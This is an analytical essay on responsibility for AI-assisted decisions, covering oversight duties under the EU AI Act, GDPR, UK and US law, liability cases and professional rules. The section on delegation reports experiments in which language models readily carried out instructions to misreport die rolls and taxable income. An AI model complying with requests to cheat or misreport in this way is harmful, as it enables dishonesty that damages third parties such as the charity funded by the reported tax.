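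The second condition is *tracing*. At least one person involved in designing or using the system must understand what it can do and how it may affect people, and must also understand that others can rightly hold her to account for it. It isn't enough for two people to each have half of this understanding. In one of their examples, programmers know a weapon's limits but assume the commanders are responsible for its use, while the commanders accept responsibility but overestimate the weapon. Similarly, a developer may know that pharmacy records omit ibuprofen, while the clinic's medical director accepts responsibility for renewals but believes the records are complete.

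An organisation can do a lot to meet these conditions by training the director, making the developer disclose the system's limits, and keeping the system away from cases it handles badly. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven suggest giving self-driving cars separate lanes if they can't deal safely with cyclists. They also hold that users have a duty to check beforehand whether a system will let them do their job, and that designers must make this check possible. A doctor offered the overnight list should therefore ask what it will show her before agreeing to sign it.

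But control is harder for designers to measure than accuracy, because someone has to decide whose reasons count and how reliably the system must respond to them. An insurer's system might respond perfectly to the insurer's wish to save money and still harm patients. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept this, since they don't claim that control makes a system good. In such a case it is at least clear whom to blame. But a well-controlled system can also cause harm that nobody could reasonably have foreseen, so good design reduces the responsibility gap without removing it.

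### Should we accept some gaps?

Danaher thinks responsibility gaps can be welcome in tragic choices, where a person has to sacrifice one serious moral claim for another. A physician who can save an 80-year-old or a 50-year-old, but not both, fails somebody whichever she chooses. She can persuade herself that the choice was easy, bear the burden, or pass the choice to someone else. If she passes it to another person, that person then bears the distress, as content moderators do when they look at traumatic posts so that other people don't have to. Danaher assumes that a machine feels no distress, so giving it the choice spares everyone, but only if people don't then insist on finding a human to hold responsible.

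He restricts the argument to tragic choices and reliable systems, and warns that people who delegate too much may lose the habit of moral judgement. The argument doesn't cover the ramipril case, because that case had a better answer that somebody could have found by asking one question.

Even in a tragic case, somebody has to decide how the system weighs age against the chance of survival, so the burden may move to that person. Danaher replies that handing over a choice can be blameless even when making it would not be. For instance, two farmers who can't agree on how to divide a field do nothing wrong by sending the dispute to an arbitrator. But an arbitrator can explain her ruling to the farmers, and a hospital would need someone to explain the system's decision to a patient's family. Danaher's argument is a good reason to blame people less for tragic choices, but a weaker reason to excuse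 a hospital from explaining them.

### When blame lands on the wrong person

Danaher also warns that a rush to close gaps can produce scapegoats. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) examines how a human operator can absorb the blame and so protect the technology's reputation, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver.

Her examples include the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. Maintenance workers trying to clear a clogged pipe accidentally cut off part of the water supply, and the reactor shut down as designed. A relief valve then jammed open and cooling water drained away. Valves on the backup supply were closed because of a mistake during a test two days earlier, and nothing in the control room showed this. The operators also had no direct display of the water level, so they inferred from other readings that there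 was too much water and switched off the remaining emergency pumps. More than a third of the reactor's core melted.

Newspapers blamed human error. A presidential commission criticised the plant's wider problems, but wrote that without "human failures" the accident would have been a minor incident. The operators did make it worse, but designers had given them a control room that hid what they needed to know, and managers had ignored the clogging for weeks.

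In a crumple zone, unlike a responsibility gap, there are people who deserve blame, but someone else gets much of it. Investigators should therefore look beyond the operator to the people who designed her screen, set her workload or ignored earlier warnings. When there is a responsibility gap, looking harder for a culprit is useless and may be unjust. A gap can also lead to a crumple zone if people want someone to blame and the operator is nearest.

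Elish's evidence is mostly press coverage and official reports on a few famous accidents, so it can't show how common crumple zones are. She also gives a counterexample, the Therac-25, a radiation machine that gave several patients massive overdoses in the 1980s. The press blamed the computer. By the time the accidents became public, months of investigation had found the manufacturer at fault, and the technicians could detect the malfunction only from patients' reports of pain.

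### When the missing fact causes the harm

Patients who answer an AI's questions could also become crumple zones, blamed for failures they had little control over. If the man with the sore knee said he took no other medicines, the log will show his answer, but the reasons for the question's wording may be hard to find in a developer's files. Who deserves blame depends on why his answer left out a medicine he was taking.

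Suppose first that he gave a false answer. If he deliberately hid the ibuprofen, he bears some responsibility for the harm to himself. The clinic may share it if it knew that patients often hide such things and didn't check where a false answer could be dangerous. If he didn't think of ibuprofen as a medicine, he made an honest mistake, and the fault lies mainly with whoever wrote a question that patients predictably misunderstand. Asking about ibuprofen by name would have prevented the mistake. Professionals have a higher standard to meet. A pharmacist who tells the system that a patient's records are clear without opening them is at fault even if she believes it, because checking them is her job.

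Someone who withheld a relevant fact is at fault if she knew it, should have realised that it mattered, had a reasonable way to report it, and had no good reason for silence. A doctor who notices the limp and leaves a comment box empty meets the first three conditions. If the system only accepts a yes or no about the kidney test, she has less opportunity to report the limp, although she could still phone the clinic if she thought the patient was in danger. Whoever removed the comment box then shares the blame. So does anyone who tells staff to answer only what the system asks, as the volunteers in Tang and colleagues' planning experiment were told.

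Patients have more freedom to stay silent than professionals do, because they have a right to some privacy and to take some risks with their own health. They have less freedom when their silence endangers other people. For example, a driver wrongs other road users if he hides his seizures from a system that renews licences.

Finally, suppose nobody asked. The patient isn't at fault, because he had no reason to guess what information the system needed. The people who decided what the system would ask are responsible, if they could have known that the question mattered. Doctors have long known that ibuprofen can be dangerous with ramipril, so leaving out the question would be careless. This is a failure of specification in Baum and colleagues' terms.

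A language model may generate its own questions, so its developer can't point to a fixed list. But the developer can test beforehand whether those questions cover painkillers, and a clinic can demand the results. If the interaction wasn't yet known, the first injury would be a true responsibility gap. Once that injury had been investigated and reported, a clinic that still didn't ask patients about painkillers would be to blame for the next one.

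### How people feel and behave when they delegate

The blame people deserve, the blame observers assign them and the responsibility they feel can all differ. Elish's headlines and studies of mock jurors judging doctors are evidence of how observers assign blame. *Don't blame me* (Faas, Uth and colleagues, 2026) asked overseers how responsible they felt.

In one experiment, 274 people supervised a simulated delivery drone through ten emergencies, such as bad weather. Each time, they saw six possible actions and had up to seven seconds to choose one or reject them all. An AI greyed out the actions it classified as unsafe, which left six, four, two or one to choose from, depending on the person's group.

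People with only one option felt less responsible for crashes than every other group. They also felt that they had known less and contributed less to the outcome, which matches the two conditions for blame. Having two options instead of six made no clear difference. The AI's help led people to choose safe actions more often only when it left them one option, and those with two did no better than those with six.

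People with one option took less responsibility themselves, but they held the developer about as responsible as the other groups did. It is less clear whether they held the AI more responsible. The paper's abstract reports no change in ratings of the AI, but the results include a significant difference between the one-option and six-option groups.

People can feel responsible for an outcome without being responsible for it. Faas and colleagues arranged the last emergency so that every action led to a crash, yet people with several options felt more responsible. Some may have been thinking of earlier crashes that they could have avoided. Still, a designer might be able to make an overseer feel responsible by adding a second button that is never the right choice. Faas and colleagues warn against such pseudo-choices, and it would be unfair to blame an overseer for not using one. Their participants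 were volunteers with little or no drone experience and nothing real at stake, so professionals may react differently.

Delegating can also change what people are willing to do. Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025), in *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, ran 13 experiments on this. In the first two main studies, with 597 and 801 participants, people saw ten die rolls in private and earned one cent for each point reported, so they could make money by lying. Some reported the rolls themselves, while others instructed a machine to do it. The results were similar in both studies:

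| Who reported the rolls | What the participant did | Honest participants |
|---|---|---|
| The participant | Reported each roll | 95% |
| A machine following rules | Stated which number to report for each roll | About 75% |
| A machine trained on examples | Picked one of three sets of example reports | About 50% |
| A machine given a goal | Set a dial between accuracy and profit | About 15% |

People cheated most when they didn't have to spell out the lie. Köbis and colleagues think that vague instructions make cheating feel less wrong because people can avoid seeing themselves as dishonest. That is plausible, but they found no clear pattern when they asked participants about their moral emotions.

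In later studies, participants wrote instructions in ordinary language for a person or a language model. With the die rolls, they didn't clearly request more cheating from machines than from people. In a second task, participants reported income taxed to fund the Red Cross, and they asked machines to declare 83% of it and people to declare 85%.

Human and AI agents differed much more. When told to cheat as much as possible, human agents complied only about 25–40% of the time, although they earned more by obeying. Language models complied in about 95% of cases in the die-roll task and 60% in the tax task. Adding an explicit ban on misreporting to the user's instructions reduced this most, but usually didn't stop it completely. The four models, which included GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, are now old, and newer ones may behave differently, but the effect of the dial doesn't depend on how any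 of these models behave.

A person who turns the dial to profit deserves as much blame as if she had typed the lie herself, because she controls the setting and can usually guess what will follow. In a separate check on the example sets, the most common prediction of what each trained machine would do was correct. She also can't share the blame with the machine, though she could share it with an employee who agreed to cheat for her. Likewise, a manager who tells an AI to shorten hospital stays without saying how deserves blame if she could foresee that it would cut off patients who still needed care, even if a physician signed every decision.

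## What does the law require of the person overseeing an AI's decisions?

Most laws on human oversight put few duties on the overseer. They require the companies and agencies that build or use AI to have someone who understands the system and can change its decisions. Several also treat a decision as fully automated if the person who signed it had no real influence on it. Many of these rules are new, and the most detailed ones, in the European Union's AI Act, won't apply until December 2027 at the earliest.

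An example makes the rules easier to compare. A reviewer sees an AI's recommendation to refuse an application, with a one-paragraph summary of the reasons. She has two minutes per file and cannot open the records behind the summary. She can confirm the refusal or change it.

### What the EU AI Act asks for

The AI Act's oversight rules cover "high-risk" systems. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview lists examples such as software that sorts CVs, scores exams or rates people's credit. The Act divides most duties between the provider, which develops a system and puts it on the market, and the deployer, which uses it. An agency that buys a system for assessing benefit claims is a deployer. The reviewer it employs is neither a provider nor a deployer, so these duties fall on the agency and its supplier.

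Article 14 governs how the provider designs the system. According to the text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, the provider must enable the overseer, "as appropriate and proportionate", to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for faults
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
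- intervene, or stop the system safely

A veto alone doesn't meet this standard. The doctor with the overnight list could strike out a renewal, but she had little basis for interpreting a green mark. Still, the abilities listed in the article are mostly abilities to watch and refuse. The article doesn't require the system to take in what the overseer knows or to reconsider when she disagrees, so a provider could comply by supplying a clear display and a working override. It is written for a supervisor or a person with decision support, and doesn't require that the person and the system work as partners.

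The requirement on automation bias is the weakest of the five because people can know about the bias and still follow bad advice, as the trained doctors in Pakistan may have done.

Employers can't avoid these rules by having someone sign off on the AI's decisions. Otherwise they could escape the duty of oversight by appointing an overseer who does nothing. Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high risk AI system* (2026) quotes draft Commission guidelines under which human involvement "has no effect on the classification of the system as high-risk". Hayes Solicitors' *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidelines on High-Risk AI* gives the example of a tool that ranks job applications, which remains high-risk even if a manager signs off on the final hire.

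### Two people for one face

Article 14 has a stricter rule for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces from a camera against a database. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent, trained people with the necessary authority have separately confirmed it. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the law, shows that the system's logs must also identify these people.

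If each checker wrongly confirms 30% of false matches and their mistakes are independent, both will confirm only 9% of them. But if each also rejects 5% of true matches, requiring both to confirm will lose almost 10% of those. The word "separately" matters because the benefit shrinks if both checkers find the same faces hard to tell apart, and disappears if the second simply trusts the first.

EU or national law can waive the second check for policing, migration, border control and asylum if lawmakers consider the requirement disproportionate. A wrong match is especially dangerous in these areas because it can lead to an arrest or a refusal of entry.

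### What the deployer owes the overseer

Article 26 requires the deployer to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the support they need. The deployer must also follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system, and suspend its use if there is reason to think the system presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. Where the deployer controls the input data, it must make sure the data are relevant and sufficiently representative for the system's purpose.

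Together, the two articles make it harder to avoid responsibility than either would alone. If the screen cannot show a claimant's records, the provider may have failed to meet Article 14. If it can, but the agency has switched that function off or allows no time to use it, the agency is more likely at fault under Article 26. The provider's instructions must describe the oversight measures, so an investigator can compare them with what the agency did.

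Under the EU AI Act, the deployer has to choose the person who oversees the system, and national authorities can fine a deployer that breaks Article 26. But the Act sets no minimum time per case, maximum caseload or required error rate for overseers, so an authority would have to judge what "necessary support" means for each job. McClune (2026) is therefore only partly fair in complaining that nobody says who the human in the loop is or how to enforce the requirement. The complaint appears in *Under the EU AI Act, the human in the loop is probably you*, an opinion piece for The Next Web about companies that hand the job to staff they already have.

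### Why the duties do not apply yet

The high-risk rules were due to start in August 2026. In July 2026 the EU postponed them through Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, known as the AI Omnibus. National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) gives the new dates:

| Type of high-risk system | Old date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| Stand-alone systems, for example in hiring, education or credit | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
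| AI in products under EU safety law, for example medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) states that technical standards and national supervisory bodies were not ready. It also softened a general duty on training. Companies previously had to ensure that staff who work with AI understood it well enough, and now have to take measures to support that understanding. The separate requirement in Article 26 for trained overseers remains.

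Two other provisions could leave some overseers without these protections for longer. Systems already in use before a cut-off date are exempt until their design changes significantly, according to the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026). Systems intended for public authorities have to comply by August 2030 even if their design hasn't changed. For AI in products such as medical devices, the Commission can limit several requirements, including Article 14, where product law already gives equal or better protection. The Commission has until August 2027 to specify those cases, so a hospital can't yet be sure how much of Article 14 will apply to its diagnostic software.

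Raposo (2026) thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and, in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, calls the changes more cosmetic than real. This is largely right for oversight, since Article 14 lists the same abilities as before.

The extra time could be useful if it produces clearer guidance. The Commission's draft guidelines are not binding and cover only which systems are high-risk, leaving the duties of providers and deployers to later documents. A draft European standard on human oversight, issued in Germany by the standards body DIN as *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), is more specific. It has sections on how quickly an overseer must react, what to do when she is overloaded, and how to test for automation bias. It also covers systems that act too fast for anyone to intervene. The public could comment on the draft until 7 October 2026, according to DIN.

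Testing for automation bias would be a real improvement over telling overseers that it exists. But DIN says the standard is mainly for organisations that supply AI systems. The deployer, not the supplier, usually decides how many files a reviewer gets in a day.

### When a score is already the decision

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which already applies, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. An organisation may be tempted to avoid this rule by putting a person at the end of the process and calling the decision human.

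The EU's highest court limited that option in 2023. A lender had refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA, a German credit agency, gave it negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA what data it held. It told her her credit score and outlined its method, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It added that its clients, not SCHUFA, made the actual decisions.

The Court of Justice of the European Union's *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023) sets out three conditions for Article 22, all of which have to hold:

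1. There is a decision. The court read this term broadly enough to include calculating a score.
2. The decision rests solely on automated processing. SCHUFA's software produced the score automatically.
3. It has a legal or similarly significant effect. The German court had found that a bank refuses the loan in almost all cases if the score is too low.

SCHUFA's score was itself an automated decision because banks gave it a determining role. The court was concerned about a gap in protection. If only the bank's refusal counted as the decision, SCHUFA would not have to explain the score, and the bank could not explain it because it generally doesn't know how SCHUFA calculated it.

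The judgment does not ban credit scores. It treats Article 22 as a prohibition with three exceptions: the decision is necessary for a contract, a law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the organisation must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. Laws that authorise automated decisions must also contain suitable safeguards. The court left the German judges to decide whether German law provided a valid exception.

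It is less clear how the ruling applies when one organisation runs the AI and also employs the reviewer. No outside agency is then withholding the explanation, and the question is whether the reviewer's involvement stops the decision from being solely automated under Article 22. In guidelines from 2018, European data protection authorities said that a token gesture is not enough. The reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data.

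This reasoning creates a problem for accurate systems, because a careful reviewer will agree with a better AI more often, making its output look more like the real decision. An agreement rate of 99% is therefore weak evidence that she is approving decisions without checking them. Planting known errors among her files, as airport security does with fake weapons, would be a better test.

The EU may still amend Article 22. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, describes the present rule as a prohibition with limited exceptions, which the Commission proposed changing. An early draft from the Council, which represents national governments, appeared to drop that change, according to EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026). Gen Temizer Erdogan Girgin's *Two-Minute Recap Data Protection Law Matters Around The Globe* (2026) reports that the Council agreed its position on the wider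 package on 21 October 2026, but that negotiations can't begin until the European Parliament adopts its own. The court's reading of Article 22 stands until those negotiations finish.

### Britain's "meaningful human involvement"

The United Kingdom kept the GDPR when it left the EU, but the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 rewrote Article 22. A decision now counts as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone judging whether human involvement is meaningful must consider, among other things, how far the decision relies on profiling, the automated use of personal data to evaluate someone.

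The Act makes the test more explicit but reduces the consequences of failing it. An organisation may now make most significant decisions automatically if it informs the people affected and lets them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Tighter limits remain for sensitive data, including health data, so using an AI to renew a ramipril prescription without meaningful human involvement would normally require the patient's explicit consent, or a legal basis that includes a substantial public interest.

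The Act doesn't define "meaningful", although ministers can make regulations about which cases qualify. The regulator's guidance on AI, first written under the old Article 22, is more concrete. Reviewers should be active, weigh up and interpret the recommendation, and consider all the available input data. They should also take other factors into account, which gives them a reason to use information the system lacks, such as a claimant's recent illness. They need the authority and competence to go against the recommendation.

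### American rules on reviewers

The United States has no general federal equivalent of Article 22. California has come closest, through privacy regulations on "automated decisionmaking technology". They cover significant decisions about jobs, housing, education, lending and healthcare, and businesses have until 1 January 2027 to comply. A technology falls under them if it replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making, and it does so unless there is human involvement. To count as involved, the reviewer must:

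- know how to interpret and use the output
- review and analyse the output and any other information relevant to the decision
- have the authority to make or change the decision on the basis of that analysis

This is one of the clearest legal definitions of a reviewer's job, and it describes decision support. But a business that meets it is exempt from the duties to notify people in advance, offer them an opt-out in many cases, and explain the technology's use on request. The business therefore has a financial reason to exaggerate what its reviewers do. The regulations also cover less than their subject matter suggests, since California's privacy law mostly does not apply to government agencies or to medical information that health privacy laws already protect.

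Several states go further for health insurance and require a clinician to make the decision. Since January 2025, California has barred an insurer's AI from denying, delaying or modifying care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a licensed physician or another competent health professional may decide whether care is medically necessary, after considering the treating clinician's recommendation and the patient's history and individual circumstances. Arizona's law, which took effect in July 2026, requires a medical director to review each denial on those grounds individually and exercise independent medical judgement, without relying solely on anyone else's recommendation. Texas has barred automated systems from making adverse determinations, even in part, since September 2025.

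These statutes address complaints like those about Cigna's batch denials, but they would not have covered the nH Predict patients, because those patients had Medicare Advantage plans, for which federal law overrides most state insurance rules. Federal regulations also require a physician or other suitable health professional to review a denial based on medical necessity, and UnitedHealth maintains that its physicians did so.

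In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge some state AI laws in court, though an executive order can't repeal a state statute.

### Who pays for the harm?

Oversight rules govern how organisations run an AI system, while liability rules determine who compensates the person it injures. EU liability rules change on 9 December 2026, when a new Product Liability Directive replaces one from 1985. National laws implementing the new directive will apply to products that reach the market after that date.

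The directive makes manufacturers pay for injuries caused by defective products even if they were not negligent, and it now expressly treats software, including AI, as a product. An injured person still has to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them. Three changes make this easier:

- A court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence, if the claim is plausible.
- A court must presume a defect if the manufacturer fails to disclose that evidence, or if the product breaks mandatory safety rules meant to prevent the kind of harm that occurred.
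- A court must also presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that it is likely.

Once Article 14 applies, a provider whose screen makes proper oversight impossible may therefore find it harder to defend against a claim. The manufacturer also can't reduce what it owes the victim by blaming a reviewer who missed the error, which removes one incentive for using her as a moral crumple zone. It may still be able to recover part of the money from her employer under national law.

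The directive covers death, injury, damage to property and loss of data, but not purely financial loss or discrimination, so someone who wrongly loses a benefit can't claim under it. It also doesn't usually apply to the clinic or agency that deployed the system, unless that organization substantially modified the system. Claims against deployers and reviewers depend mainly on national negligence law, and the Commission has withdrawn a proposed AI liability directive that would have made fault easier to prove. IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs* points out that how closely the overseer followed the provider's instructions will matter in such disputes.

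In an American case, a jury divided fault between a manufacturer and the person supervising its machine. In 2019 a driver in Florida was using Tesla's Autopilot, which steers and controls speed but requires the driver to stay attentive. He bent down to look for a dropped phone, and the car ran through a junction and hit a parked vehicle, killing a young woman and seriously injuring her companion. In August 2025 the jury found the driver 67% responsible and Tesla 33%. It set compensation at about $129 million, of which Tesla was to pay about $43 million, plus $200 million in punitive damages. Tesla said it would appeal.

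The jury held the driver mainly responsible for not watching the road, but it also held Tesla responsible for designing and marketing a system that depended on his attention. Under the new EU rule, if a court had found the car defective, the victims could have claimed all their compensation from Tesla, regardless of the driver's share of the fault. The case is an imperfect guide to office work because a driver can look up and see the road, while the reviewer with two minutes per file can't see the records at all.

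### Two minutes per file

That reviewer would fail most of these tests, mainly because she sees only a summary and cannot open the records. Two minutes might be enough for a simple claim if she had the records, but more time alone would not let her check the summary.

| Rule | How it would probably apply to her review |
|---|---|
| EU AI Act, once in force | Her employer has given her the power to override but not the support to use it well. The provider may also be in breach. |
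| GDPR, Article 22 | The decision is probably solely automated, so it needs one of the three exceptions. |
| UK data protection law | Her involvement is probably not meaningful. The decision can still be lawful with safeguards, but sensitive data need a stronger basis. |
| California privacy rules | She cannot analyse other relevant information, so the business must treat the technology as replacing her. |
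| California insurance law | If the case is a denial of care, she cannot consider the patient's history, so her decision is unlawful even if she is a physician. |
| EU product liability | Her failure to catch a defect does not reduce what the manufacturer owes an injured person. |

The table assumes that a court or regulator finds out how she works. On paper, her employer can show a named reviewer, a training certificate and a working override button. Investigators would need logs of how long she spent on each file and which records she could open.

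At two minutes each, the reviewer gets through 210 files in a seven-hour day. If a proper check takes ten minutes, she can do 42, so the agency would have to pay five reviewers instead of one. It could instead let the AI approve straightforward claims and send only proposed refusals to a person. In Britain, or under an exception to Article 22, it could also automate decisions openly and offer a thorough review to anyone who objects. That would at least be more honest than a two-minute check, although people who don't know how to object would get no review.

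Her own legal position is less certain. She faces no personal penalty under most of these rules, but an injured person could still allege that she was negligent. She would have a stronger defence if she had told her employer in writing that she couldn't see the records.

### People who supply facts but approve nothing

All these rules focus on the people who review or make decisions. They contain much less about people in the context role, such as a patient who answers an AI's questions or a pharmacist it consults about a drug.

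Article 14 protects only people assigned to oversee an AI system. It gives a pharmacist who answers one question from a system no right to learn the reason for the question, see how the system used her answer, or add information it didn't request. Article 26 requires deployers to ensure that input data is relevant and representative where they control it, but doesn't explicitly require them to ask an individual what the records leave out. A clinic's data might represent its patients very well as a group but omit the fact that one of them takes ibuprofen.

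Data protection law gives the affected person more opportunity to be heard. The GDPR requires personal data to be accurate and, where necessary, up to date, and its safeguards for automated decisions include the chance to express a point of view. But organisations can offer that chance after the decision. This may be soon enough for a refused loan, which a bank can reconsider, but could be too late for a prescription.

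California's insurance law is better on timing because it requires the reviewing clinician to consider the patient's circumstances before denying care. But the insurer works from the medical record and what the treating clinician has passed on, and has no general duty to ask the patient for missing information.

Liability law treats the person who supplies the facts mainly as someone who may be at fault. Under the new directive, a court can reduce or refuse compensation if the injured person's own fault contributed to the damage. Suppose the man with the sore knee answered "no" when the system asked whether he took any other medicines. The manufacturer could argue that he caused part of the harm. He could reply that, under the same directive, a system is defective if it relies on a question that patients predictably misunderstand. A court would have to decide whether "other medicines" was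 a clear enough way to ask about a painkiller bought without a prescription.

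## What must doctors, lawyers, engineers and auditors answer for?

Professionals must answer for all the work they sign, including any part that an AI produced. A doctor, lawyer, engineer or auditor who approves work without checking it properly can lose the right to practise, and blaming the software is rarely a defence. These rules suit cases where AI helps a professional decide, but they give much less guidance when the professional only supplies facts to a system that makes the decision.

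### What a licence adds

An ordinary employee answers mainly to her employer. A licensed professional also answers to a regulator, which usually includes members of her own profession and can end her career. In return for the exclusive right to do certain work, she takes on duties to people who don't employ her. An engineer must protect everyone who crosses her bridge, and an auditor must protect the investors who rely on a company's accounts, even though the company pays her.

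Courts and regulators judge her work differently. In a malpractice case, the court asks whether she met the standard of care, roughly what a reasonably competent colleague would have done in the same circumstances, and whether any failure to meet it caused harm. A regulator can act even if nobody came to harm. If the doctor with the overnight list signs sixty renewals without reading them and every patient stays well, none of them can claim compensation, but her medical board could still discipline her.

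An engineer can hand over tasks to an AI system, but not the judgement that her licence certifies. Engineers Europe's *Advice Note to the Engineering Community in an era of AI* (2026), guidance from a federation of national engineering bodies, treats the authority to sign off work as personal, so she can't delegate it to a tool. She should approve only work that she understands well enough to justify.

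### Lawyers and invented cases

In July 2024, the American Bar Association (ABA) issued Formal Opinion 512, which explains how its model rules apply to generative AI. The opinion is advisory, but most states base their binding rules on the ABA's model. Under the opinion, lawyers must understand what a tool can and can't do, check its output, and get a client's informed consent before giving confidential information to a tool that learns from its users. They may not rely on AI alone to advise clients or negotiate their claims.

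The ABA also applies Rule 5.3 to AI. The rule requires lawyers to make reasonable efforts to ensure that help from nonlawyers, such as paralegals, is compatible with the lawyers' own duties. In 2012 the ABA changed the rule's title from nonlawyer "assistants" to "assistance", which makes it easier to apply to software. Unlike a paralegal, an AI can't lose its job for making up a case, so the rule still fits AI imperfectly.

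How much a lawyer must check depends on the tool and the task. In one of the ABA's examples, a lawyer who uses AI to summarise a large set of contracts doesn't have to read them all if she has already checked the AI's summaries of a smaller set against the contracts and found them accurate. This is sensible, but a small test is weak evidence. If she checks 100 summaries and finds no errors, up to about 3% of the rest could still be wrong, or about 150 in a set of 5,000.

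Courts have mostly punished lawyers for skipping a much easier check, which is whether the cases they cite exist. Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* is a public list of decisions about AI-invented material in court filings. It had about 712 decisions in late December 2025, around 90% of them from that year, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025). It had 1,398 in early May 2026. By 10 October it had 2,184, including 1,492 from the United States, according to the software vendor Vaquill (2026).

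That is about five new entries a day both before and after May, so the problem is large but may no longer be accelerating. More than half of the 50 newest entries in early May involved people representing themselves, who have no law licence that could be taken away. The lawyers' penalties ranged from a warning to $17,200 in costs and a referral to the bar.

The consequences were more serious in *Payne v. State*, which the Supreme Court of Georgia decided on 5 May 2026. The court suspended a prosecutor from appearing before it for six months, ordered 12 hours of legal education, vacated the trial court's order and sent the case back. Charlotin lists two invented cases and two misrepresented ones, and attributes the AI use to both the prosecutor and a judge, which would mean two legal professionals failed to catch the false citations.

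Lawyers still need to check the answers they get from specialist tools. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites research by Magesh and colleagues, who found hallucination rates of 17–33% in legal research tools that retrieve real documents before answering. Newer versions may do better, but even at a 17% rate, there is a 61% chance that at least one of five independent answers contains a hallucination.

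Looking up a case takes a few minutes, so a lawyer who cites one that doesn't exist has little excuse. UNC Law Library notes that one state changed its court rules in 2026 to require filers to verify that their authorities exist and that they have cited them accurately. But this check can't reveal a relevant case that the AI failed to find, just as rereading the patient's drug list can't reveal the ibuprofen missing from it.

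### Doctors who follow or reject the AI

The Federation of State Medical Boards, which represents the bodies that license American doctors, said in April 2024 guidance that a doctor who chooses to use AI accepts responsibility for how she responds to its recommendations. Under the guidance, she should be able to explain why she followed a recommendation and should record her reasons for departing from one. State boards don't have to adopt this guidance.

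The American Medical Association, which represents doctors, puts more emphasis on matching liability to control of the risk. Under a policy it adopted in 2019, an organisation that makes doctors use an AI in a way that prevents them from reducing the risk should bear the liability. The association also wants developers of autonomous systems to accept liability when those systems fail. Its policy isn't law, and it suits the association's members.

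Legal scholars have worried that the standard of care discourages doctors from following good AI advice when it departs from usual treatment. Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026), in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, tested this concern on American and German adults. They also included German physicians because German courts rely heavily on court-appointed medical experts. The analysis covered 2,808 people who took part in 2023 and 2024.

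Each participant read about a woman with ovarian cancer whose doctor gave her either a standard or a nonstandard dose of chemotherapy, after which she got worse. The hospital's AI had recommended one of the two doses, and the doctor had accepted or rejected its advice. Participants rated from 1 to 7 whether other reasonably careful doctors could have made the same decision. The averages were:

| Dose the doctor gave | Dose the AI recommended | American adults | German adults | German physicians |
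|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Standard | 5.45 | 5.24 | 6.03 |
| Standard | Nonstandard | 5.03 | 4.94 | 5.79 |
| Nonstandard | Nonstandard | 5.16 | 4.80 | 6.07 |
| Nonstandard | Standard | 4.74 | 4.73 | 5.31 |

(The paper prints 60.07 for the German physicians' highest average, an obvious slip.)

American adults rated a doctor's decision 0.42 points more reasonable when it matched the AI's advice, whichever dose the doctor gave, but only 0.29 points more reasonable when the dose was standard. They therefore judged a doctor who gave an unusual treatment on the AI's advice to be about as reasonable as one who gave the usual treatment against it. This suggests that following an AI's advice carries less legal risk than some scholars feared.

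The differences are small, though, and they are in ratings rather than verdicts. Tacconelli and colleagues describe accepting and rejecting nonstandard advice as statistically equivalent in all three groups. That description is generous for the 248 German physicians, because the plausible range extends to a 0.67-point preference for accepting nonstandard advice, almost as large as their 0.72-point preference for accepting standard advice.

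### What mock jurors think of radiologists

A radiologist who misses something that an AI detected may be in more trouble than one who had no AI. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes an experiment in which more than 1,300 people judged a hypothetical malpractice case. In one version, a radiologist had missed bleeding in a stroke patient's brain. The share of mock jurors who sided with the patient depended on what they read about the AI:

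- **No AI involved:** just over 56%
- **The AI also missed the bleed:** 50%
- **The AI found the bleed:** nearly 75%
- **The AI also missed it, and jurors learned its false omission rate:** about 33%

The false omission rate is the share of an AI's all-clear results that are wrong. If an AI clears 1,000 scans and five of those patients have a bleed, the rate is 0.5%. Michael Bernstein, who led the study, thinks people often assume that AI is perfect, and that learning its error rates makes them more sympathetic to a radiologist who contradicts it.

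The radiologist's way of working matters too. In a follow-up, Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception*, 282 mock jurors read that an AI had flagged a scan and that the radiologist had wrongly found no bleed. If the radiologist looked at the scan only once, after the AI's warning, 74.7% faulted the radiologist. If there was also a first reading before the warning, 52.9% did, according to AuntMinnie's *Can AI reduce malpractice risk for radiologists?*

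Reading the scan twice didn't help this patient, because the radiologist missed the bleed both times. Jurors seem to have given the radiologist credit for forming an independent opinion. A first reading without the AI may improve care if the radiologist takes it seriously, but a hospital could add a hasty first reading for legal protection.

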